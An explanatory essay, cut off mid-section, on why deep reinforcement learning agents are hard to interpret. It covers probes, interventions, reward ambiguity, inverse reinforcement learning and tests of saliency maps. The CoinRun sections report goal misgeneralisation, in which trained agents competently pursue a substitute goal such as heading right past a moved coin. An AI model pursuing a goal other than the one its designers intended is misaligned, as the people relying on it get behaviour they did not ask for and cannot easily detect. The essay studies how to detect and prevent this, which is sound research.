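# Why deep reinforcement learning agents are hard to interpret

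## What is a deep reinforcement learning agent, and what would it mean to interpret one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program is called the agent, and everything outside it that responds to its actions is called the environment. After each action, the environment returns a number, which is the reward. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and the reward for a good one may arrive only many steps later. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent picks actions using a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random and change a little at a time during training. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists Go, Atari games, StarCraft II and robotics among the method's successes. Developers now also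 use the method to fine-tune large language models.

Training produces a network that does well at a task, but no explanation of how or why it does. Interpretability researchers try to provide that explanation, and what counts as success depends a good deal on which question they ask about the agent.

### The training loop

Training runs through four steps, over and over:

1. Observe. The network receives a description of the current situation, such as the pixels of a screen or a list of numbers.
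2. Act. The network computes a probability for each available action, and the program draws one.
3. Receive reward. The environment moves to a new situation and returns a number, which is often zero.
4. Adjust the weights. After a batch of moves, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly, so that actions which led to more reward than expected become likelier in similar situations and disappointing ones become rarer.

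*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) ran this loop for 250 million moves to train one agent on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

The function that turns situations into choices of action is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in situation, or state, $s$. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

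$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that about $1/(1-\gamma)$ future steps matter, which is roughly 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

The true value of a state is the average return that follows it under the current policy, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. The agent's value function is its learned estimate of that number, which is where the "expected" in step 4 comes from. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, called the advantage, is positive when the action has a higher average return than the policy does in that state. Proximal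 policy optimization, one of the most widely used algorithms, makes such actions more probable while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. A deep Q-network instead estimates $Q$ for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Fetching a key

Door Key is a small task that illustrates these quantities. A wall splits a grid into two rooms. The agent and a key start in one room, and the goal square is in the other, behind a locked door. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page lists seven actions, two of which do nothing here. The other five are turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, and toggle (which opens the door). The agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 tiles, each coded as three numbers, so the network receives 147 numbers and the direction the agent faces. The reward is $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{maximum steps})$ for reaching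 the goal and 0 for failing. The agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

If the limit is 100 steps and the agent reaches the goal on its twentieth move, the reward is 0.82. The return from the start is $0.99^{19} \times 0.82 \approx 0.68$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 0.11 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent takes the same route every time, the value at $\gamma = 0.99$ rises from 0.68 at the start to 0.79 with five moves left.

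An untrained agent rarely gets that far. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action works only in the very few states where the agent faces the key, and the open action works only in the single state where it holds the key and faces the door. Random moves therefore produce long runs of zero rewards, which give the agent nothing to learn from. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) still uses the task, along with a harder version in which the key may lie in any of six rooms.

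An agent's state distribution is how often it meets each state. Early in training, nearly all of the Door Key agent's experience comes from the first room. Once it can open the door, its training data also include the second room. The agent's policy therefore affects the data it learns from. A network that learns to label photographs doesn't have this problem, because its outputs don't change its training photographs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the policy's effect on the data and the long-term consequences of actions as reasons why interpretation is generally harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning.

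Sometimes the state distribution explains a behaviour almost by itself. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes an agent that rarely moved up or down after a certain point in training. The landmarks in its game often lay almost on a horizontal line, so it seldom needed to move vertically.

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training. The converged model is the network at the end of training, when its return has stopped rising. An agent can keep changing after its return levels off. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* found policies that kept changing after the return curve levelled off and, in a simulated warehouse, policies that settled before the curve did. *Grounding Insight* (2026) found that, in a small grid task, a signal tied to value updates continued after the agent's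 behaviour seemed to have stopped changing. Two runs on the same task that differ only in their seed, the random starting number, can also end in different agents.

### Four questions about one agent

Suppose a trained Door Key agent turns left. Someone who asks for an interpretation may want any of four things.

The narrowest question is why the agent made that one turn. A good answer identifies the cause, such as the key being on the left, and implies that the agent would have turned the other way if the key had been on the other side. Saliency maps, which are pictures marking the parts of the input that most affect the output, are a popular way to try to answer this question.

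Someone about to put the agent into new grids instead needs to predict what it will do there, for example if there are two keys or the door is already open. In training, where the door always starts locked, an agent that has learned "fetch the key, then go to the door" behaves the same as one whose policy checks whether the door is open. In a grid where the door starts open, the first agent will waste moves fetching the key, while the second will walk straight through.

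People also want to know what the agent is pursuing. "Pursuing" is shorthand for behaving competently in ways that bring about a particular result, even in changed circumstances. The designer rewards reaching the goal square, but if that square was in the same corner of every training grid, an agent that heads for the corner would earn the same return as one that heads for the square. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in the video game CoinRun. They trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and when they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. In another of their tasks, where only opening chests earned reward, the agent prioritised collecting keys over opening chests. Whether an observer would notice depends on the level. According to *Mitigating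 Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent that prefers keys behaves much like one that prefers chests in most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but takes long detours in most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

Finally, one can ask what algorithm the network runs. The Door Key agent might reach the key through learned reactions to what is in front of it, or it might plan a route before moving, and its moves could be identical in both cases. Bush and colleagues studied this question in their Sokoban agent and found evidence of planning that resembles a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

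Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. We can know that the key's position caused the left turn without knowing whether the agent would keep collecting keys it has no use for. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of moves or a single action. It has no category at that level for the agent's goal or its algorithm, which suggests that the field has mostly tried to explain behaviour.

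### Readable weights, unreadable network

Anyone who has an agent's file can print every weight and repeat by hand the arithmetic that turns an observation into an action, but the network can still be a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. An agent on a researcher's own computer is a black box only because it is too complicated.

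The calculation is hard to interpret partly because it is large, but mostly because its individual numbers do not match anything a person would name. The Sokoban agent has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, and it updates all 6,144 numbers three times before every move. Printing them gives a complete record of the network's activity, but no single number in that record means "push this box left".

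Concepts are meant to connect the two levels. A concept is a property of a situation that people can name, formally defined as a function that assigns each input to one of a few classes. "The agent holds the key" has two classes, true and false. Bush and colleagues used a concept with five classes. It assigns each square the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or "never" if the agent won't push one off it.

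A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a concept from the network's activity. They run the agent, record the activity $g$ at each step, label it with the correct class, and fit a list of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$. The probe scores each class by $l_k = w_k^\top g$ and picks the class with the highest score. For the box-pushing concept, the probe has 160 weights, 32 for each of five classes. A classifier that small cannot do much computation, so if it predicts the concept accurately, the information was probably already in the network's activity.

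However, a probe may find information in the network's activity only because that information is already in the input. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse than the probes on the network's activity. The key example needs the same check. In the version of the task in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the observation includes whether the agent has collected the key. A probe could read "holds the key" straight from the observation, so finding it inside the network would show very little. A concept about the future, such as "the agent will go through the door within ten moves", would be a better test.

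A network may represent a concept without using it to choose actions. Researchers test for this with interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input or the internal activity, and check whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a common form, activation patching, which overwrites the activity of chosen components with other values, such as those recorded on a different input, and measures the effect on the output. In Door Key, one could overwrite the activity for "no key" with the activity for "has key". If that representation drives behaviour, the agent should head for the door without the key. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they altered their agent's internal plans and got it to carry out different ones.

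Interpretation aims for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. "It turned left to fetch the key" is plausible whatever the network computed, because a person would have turned left for that reason. A usual test of faithfulness, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, is to remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and see whether performance drops, then remove the others instead and see whether it holds up. This test can mislead when removing a feature creates a situation the agent never met in training. The Door Key agent, for example, never trained on a grid with a locked door and no key, so it might do badly there simply because the grid is unfamiliar.

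### Explaining a network or building a readable one

Probes and interventions explain a network that has already been trained, and researchers call such explanations post-hoc. The alternative is to build an agent whose policy people can read from the start. The policy could be a decision tree, a list of rules, or a network with a concept bottleneck, which is a layer of named concepts that every decision must pass through. A short list of rules would be nearly enough for Door Key: if the agent doesn't have the key, it goes to the key; if it has the key and the door is locked, it goes to the door; if the door is open, it goes to the goal.

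Rudin argues for using readable models wherever the stakes are high. Her reasoning is that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and one that agreed in every respect would make the black box redundant. This argument is aimed at explanations that are second models imitating the first. It has less force against a probe backed by an intervention, because researchers using one make a narrower claim and test it on the original network. Readable agents have also been difficult to build. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no general, well-performing method that made a deep reinforcement learning agent's actions or intent transparent.

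Why, then, are these agents so hard to understand? Three explanations are on offer, and all of them are claims that evidence could count against:

- The agent's reasons are hidden, in that its reward, its weights and its behaviour do not reveal what it computes or pursues.
- Most methods for finding those reasons need much human labour, because people have to guess the concepts, label the data and make sense of the results. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls the methods of mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of a network's internal computations, labour-intensive and largely limited to small or simplified models. Sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite internal activity as a few active features out of many, are one attempt to hand part of the work to machines.
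- Studying only the converged model misses how its concepts formed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has generally put describing what trained networks have learned ahead of explaining how and why those mechanisms arise.

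## Why can an agent's reasons not be read from its reward, its weights or its behaviour?

The reward measures how well things went, but not which decisions made them go well, even though it is the one part of the system that a person wrote with a purpose in mind. A Door Key agent that reaches the goal on its twentieth move gets 0.82 whether it searched for the key or found it by chance. Turning to bring the key into view gets an immediate reward of 0, as does a wasted step along a wall.

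More detailed rewards have the same limitation. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents in ForageWorld, a survival game in which the agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Its reward at each step is

$$R = 0.1 \times \big(1 + \text{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\big)$$

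where sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent with all four levels above 5 gets 0.5. If one level drops below 5 it gets 0.3, and the number is the same whether the agent is short of food or short of sleep, although it should do different things in the two cases. The formula also has no term for exploring or for remembering where food is, and the trained agents did both.

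Some agents behave purposefully with no reward from the environment. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that gives the agent a single target state $g$ and never a reward. The agent learns to represent each state $s$ as a list of numbers $\psi(s)$. The paper proves that the policy maximises a discounted sum of $\psi(s_t)^\top \psi(g)$, the similarity between each state the agent visits and the target. The proof assumes that training aligns the representation of each move with the average representation of the states that follow it. This similarity works like a reward that comes from the network itself. During training, it falls along routes that failed to reach the target and, once the agent has found the target, rises along the route that worked. The theory predicted that the agent would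 head for states with high similarity even when they were far from the target, and experiments confirmed this. An explanation of such an agent therefore has to start from its representations.

### A value folds many futures into one number

The agent's value function gives a separate forecast for each state, but each forecast is a single number. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.81 could mean a certain reward of 1 on the third move from now, an 81% chance of a reward of 1 on the next move, or a reward of 0.081 on every move forever.

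Researchers can undo part of this folding. The expected sum of rewards equals the sum of the expected rewards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+i+1} \mid S_t = s]$$

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) uses this identity to estimate the terms on the right as a list, which shows when the agent expects each reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits action values in the same way, and also by reward component if the designer built the reward from several. These forecasts may not match what the policy does, as happened in an experiment described below.

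The weights are even harder to read. The ForageWorld network has about 6.5 million of them, and its memory is a layer of 512 units whose activity carries over from one step to the next. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used linear regressions to predict the agent's position from this activity. The information was spread across many units, with no single unit for position, and overlapping groups of units contributed to predictions of past and future positions. This spread depends partly on how the network is trained. When the researchers removed most of the weights during training, aiming for 90%, agents performed about as well and their positions became somewhat easier to decode. The units for past and future positions also separated more clearly. But the researchers still had to choose position as the thing to look for and record the true positions before fitting the regressions.

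### The same behaviour under different rewards

An agent's reasons can't be read from its behaviour either. Suppose a corridor has three squares, $s_0$, $s_1$ and a goal. The agent can step left, step right or wait, and the episode ends when it enters the goal. Very different rewards would make always stepping right the best thing to do, even though an agent that does this seems to have an obvious aim.

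One family of such rewards comes from shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R' = R + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

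Let the original reward be 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Set $\Phi(s_1) = 2$ and the other potentials to 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $s_1$ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| $s_1$ to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1 |
| wait at $s_1$ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| $s_1$ back to $s_0$ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

The best actions are the same in both columns, and so is the best return from $s_0$, which is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ with the original reward and $1.8 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0.9$ with the shaped one. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might still conclude that the designer wanted the agent at $s_1$ and wanted to keep it out of the goal. In that column, waiting at $s_1$ gives −0.2 per step and entering the goal gives −1, but waiting forever adds up to $-0.2/(1-0.9) = -2$, so entering the goal is better.

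This works because the added terms cancel along any path. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which the agent's actions can't affect. The return from $s_0$ therefore doesn't change, and every return from $s_1$ drops by 2. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from changes such as rescaling, this is the only kind of addition that preserves the best policy in every environment, though many other changes preserve it in a particular one.

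### What watching an agent can establish

Inferring a reward from behaviour is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit an agent that behaves optimally in a known environment. Write the rewards for the states as a list $R$. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and $P_a$ the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

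$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the list of state values, so the condition is that no action leads, on average, to a better next state than the policy's own action does. Usually a region of rewards meets this condition. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that a reward of zero everywhere always meets it, since every policy is optimal under that reward.

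An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. Suppose it picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $A$ is the advantage of the action under the best policy and $\beta$ sets how consistent the agent is. It then makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so an observer can work out how much worse each action is from how often the agent takes it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that two ambiguities remain even with unlimited data. One is potential shaping, and the other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. The corridor shows why the observer can't detect shaping. Going back from $s_1$ to $s_0$ before heading for the goal lowers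 the return by 0.19 in both columns, compared with entering the goal directly, so the agent would make this mistake equally often under either reward.

The value function does distinguish the two columns, since $s_1$ is worth 1 under the original reward and −1 under the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues showed that, in general, knowing the values of all actions removes the ambiguity from shaping and leaves only the ambiguity about outcomes. Examining the network can therefore, in principle, provide information that watching the agent in the same environment cannot, however long we watch. That information helps explain the agent only if its learned values are accurate and its policy follows them.

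How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. Any reward that fits the agent's behaviour is enough to reproduce it in the same environment, but predicting behaviour in a changed environment is much riskier. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can have any average value for actions whose outcomes differ in another. That result requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, and all of their theorems concern finite environments with fully visible states.

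The main reply is that an observer can study the agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh separate harmless ambiguity, such as whether rewards are in dollars or cents, from ambiguity that arises because the observer hasn't yet seen a situation in which two candidate rewards would lead to different actions. If the observer can choose how the environment responds to actions, a few well-chosen environments remove the second kind. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) found that, for agents whose choices are random in a known way, two environments with different dynamics or discount factors are typically enough to determine the reward up to an additive constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that one environment is never enough in this setting, and that two are enough only if they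 differ sufficiently.

In the corridor, for example, an agent that planned with $\gamma = 0.5$ would still go to the goal under the original reward. Under the shaped reward from the table, it would stop at $s_1$, because waiting there forever would now give a return of $-0.2/(1-0.5) = -0.4$, while entering the goal would give $-1$. An observer could therefore tell from the agent's behaviour which of the two rewards it had.

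I think this reply is right about ideal agents, but its assumptions fit trained networks badly. The discount factor is part of training, so changing it means training another agent. The proofs also assume that the agent acts well in every environment the observer picks. A network may get stuck in an unfamiliar grid because it never learned to cope there, and then its actions reveal little about any goal.

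Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, challenge the assumption that the agent is competent. They describe an agent as a reward $R$ paired with a planner $p$ that turns rewards into policies. Any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ explains the observed policy $\pi$, and for every reward, some planner produces $\pi$. Our corridor agent may have a reward for reaching the goal and a planner that maximises reward. It may instead have a penalty for reaching the goal and a planner that minimises reward, or zero reward everywhere and a planner that always outputs "step right". Observing the agent in more environments doesn't settle which reward it has, because maximising a reward and minimising its negative produce the same behaviour in every environment.

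Preferring simple explanations of an agent's behaviour does not rule out the absurd ones. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, an explanation pairs a reward function with a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that several degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. Negating the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation a person would find sensible needs a longer program. An observer therefore needs further assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

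This argument is about inferring human preferences from a policy alone. People who study a trained agent usually also have the training reward, the algorithm and the network. They can reasonably assume that the agent is good at something that earned reward in training, which rules out an agent that prefers to avoid the goal but always reaches it by mistake. But several different goals may have earned the same reward.

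### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues' 2022 experiment on moved coins is the standard example. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10, and nothing else earns reward. The researchers used proximal policy optimization to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Agents would therefore have earned the same return whether their goal was to get the coin, go right, go to the wall or do whatever brings reward.

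The agents ran past moved coins much less often when the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. Agents trained without any moved coins still missed them somewhat less often than a policy blind to coins would have, though not necessarily because the coin attracted them. *CoinRun* (2023) calls it plausible that its own standard agent's small advantage came merely from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

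To find out which substitute goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, while one heading right should keep going. The agent kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. Its value function, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Although the designer had rewarded the coin, the policy went right, and inferring the agent's goal from its value function would have wrongly identified the wall as the goal.

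The wall test worked because the researchers had thought of both hypotheses and could build a level to tell them apart. They accept that other goals might also fit the same behaviour. In another task, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). The training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and its training.

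Before we can call any of this a goal, we need a way to tell an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing from one that is just failing. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path: it came either from an agent maximising some reward or from a "device", a fixed rule linking observations to actions. If the path is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, and the return is low, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a 20 by 20 grid, the agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that headed efficiently to the wrong square and 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered. The researchers generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained networks, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

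Later work has mostly looked at how to prevent the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. It isn't clear how far this generalises. When the original researchers varied the position of a piece of cheese within one corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. *CoinRun* instead let its agent continue learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward there, and reports that the agent then pursued the coin.

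*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training agents to minimise their worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Ordinary training raises average return, so a rare level in which the coin is somewhere unusual has little influence. Minimising the worst regret gives such levels much more weight. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst regret.

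None of these fixes reveals which goal a given agent has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer by testing whether people can predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests the agents from each in over 250 new environments. This range is much broader than a handful of games, but the experimenters still have to think of environments in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. A shortcut can go unnoticed for years, as one did in the Atari game Pong, if nobody tries a change that would expose it.

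### What closer watching adds

A more hopeful view is that researchers have observed agents poorly. They mostly compare reward curves, whereas biologists have long had better methods for studying animals, which can't be asked about their goals. The best support for this view comes from ForageWorld, where the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96 grid of squares. Food patches run out as the agent eats and refill slowly, and the layout changes with each episode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained standard agents with memory for 3 billion steps each, then studied them in arenas they had never seen.

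Movement records alone revealed much about the agents' strategy. In a new arena, the agents made loops out from their starting point and back, each in a new direction, until they had covered most of the area. They then travelled fairly directly between food patches they had already found. The reward included no bonus for exploring, and the researchers had not expected such an orderly strategy. The researchers also changed the game so that some agents couldn't hurt predators. These agents moved in similar ways to the normal agents and survived about as long, so the normal agents probably survived by evasion rather than fighting.

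To learn why an agent returned to one patch and not another, the researchers also fitted a regression to 7,978 such choices by five agents. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, which are the food in this game. The coefficients for these two factors were about 0.6 and 0.5 in absolute value, and all the others were below 0.1. Agents tended to avoid patches where they had met predators, and slightly preferred patches where they had estimated their own position poorly. The effect of time spent at a patch is unclear, because the main text describes a mild preference for longer stays but the full regression has a small negative coefficient.

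This is much more informative than a reward curve, but it is a statistical summary, not the agent's decision rule. The regression's pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, is only 0.12, where 0 means the factors explain nothing. A person also chose the list of factors, so the regression could not have detected a reason that wasn't on it.

Planning was much harder to study from behaviour. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a later article with the same title, calls it very difficult to tell an agent that plans from one that decides step by step or follows a simple rule "using behavior alone". The team needed the network's internal activity to study planning. A linear regression on the 512 memory units predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than a simple baseline did, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

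The main agents had to predict their own current position as well as earn reward. In agents trained without this extra task, movement patterns barely differed, but the regressions could no longer predict position better than chance. Returns were also lower in large arenas, though not in small ones. Agents that move in much the same way can therefore differ in what a linear regression finds inside them. The failed regressions don't prove that the position information was missing, since the network might have stored it in a more complicated form.

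The same comparison weakens the evidence for planning. The training task had pushed the network to represent its current position, so the regressions partly recovered something the researchers had put there. Nobody trained the network to predict future positions, but if an agent represents its current position and keeps moving in one direction, its position 50 steps later is fairly predictable, whether or not it has a plan. To find out whether the agent is planning, researchers would have to change the network's internal activity and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent.

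## Do the usual explanations hold up when they are tested?

Researchers produce most explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents from outside the network, by changing the input, watching the output, and presenting what they find as a picture, a chart or a sentence. Such an explanation may be unfaithful to the network, or it may be accurate but not help anyone predict what an agent will do, choose between agents or repair one. Researchers test faithfulness with experiments on the agent, and usefulness with experiments on people.

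The usual explanations are tested, and hold up, less often than one might expect. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 published claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only 3.

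### How a saliency map is made

One widely used method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the network's output changes. Their agents see the game as frames of 80 by 80 grey pixels, and the method has five steps:

1. Take the current frame $I_t$ and pick a point $(i,j)$ on it.
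2. Blur the frame near that point only. Give each pixel $p$ a weight $m_p$ between 0 and 1, highest at the point and fading with distance. If $B_t$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, each pixel of the altered frame $I'_t$ is a weighted mix of the blurred and the original pixel:

$$I'_t(p) = m_p\, B_t(p) + (1 - m_p)\, I_t(p)$$

3. Run the network on the original frames $I_{1:t}$, and again on $I'_{1:t}$, which is the same sequence with the last frame altered. Each time, record $\pi_u$, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities.
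4. Compute the saliency of the point, which is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

5. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 blurred frames, then stretch the resulting grid over the screen as a colour.

Suppose an agent gives three actions scores of 2, 1 and 0. If blurring a patch lowers the top score to 1, the patch has a saliency of 0.5, and the agent no longer prefers its original action. If blurring another patch raises all three scores by 1, that patch has a saliency of 1.5. But action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the second blur doesn't change what the agent does. A bright patch therefore shows that the scores are sensitive to a blur there, but not necessarily that the agent's choice depends on it.

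Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained networks to copy a strong agent, with "hint pixels" at the top of each frame encoding the move that agent would make. Control networks got random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups of networks apart by watching them play, but the method's maps of them clearly differed in all three games. This is good evidence that the method can reveal when an agent relies heavily on one part of the screen.

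Researchers usually want to conclude more than that. In Pong, for example, the maps barely highlighted the ball while the agent was lining up its winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent's strategy was to exploit a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves.

### Changing the game to check the claim

In all 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed, researchers took the bright regions of a saliency map to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Some of the claims would be hard to test. For example, it isn't clear what observation would count against the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

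The researchers therefore proposed a standard form for such claims: something is salient, so the agent has learned to represent a certain concept, which leads to a certain behaviour. If such a claim is right, the saliency should follow the concept when the game changes. They tested three claims using ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which experimenters can set the game's state directly. ToyBox draws each altered situation as the game would, whereas blurring a patch produces an image the game never draws.

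The best known of the three claims is about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the area around it, so people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues found that the saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell if it moved left and rose if it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene didn't produce a mirrored map either.

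The other two claims concern Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the display, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals, or filled it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Across the four changes, the correlation between the effect on reward and the effect on saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

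They had also noticed that enemies seemed more salient when they were close, as if the agent was watching for collisions. Across 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency for the five enemies. Moving the enemies nearer or further away made almost no difference to their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

None of the three claims held up as stated, but they failed for different reasons. The Amidar maps correctly highlighted the score, since the agent did worse when it changed, but they didn't show how the agent used it. The Breakout maps may accurately reflect a network that reacts to gaps in one part of the wall. If so, the mistake was to infer from a bright patch that the agent has the concept of a tunnel. The claim about enemies failed because the pattern people saw was never in the data.

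Atrey and colleagues chose these claims because they were popular or looked interesting, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of published claims are false.

### Scoring maps by computer

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested saliency maps without having anyone interpret them. They compared five methods of producing them on deep Q-networks, using 1,000 states from each of four games.

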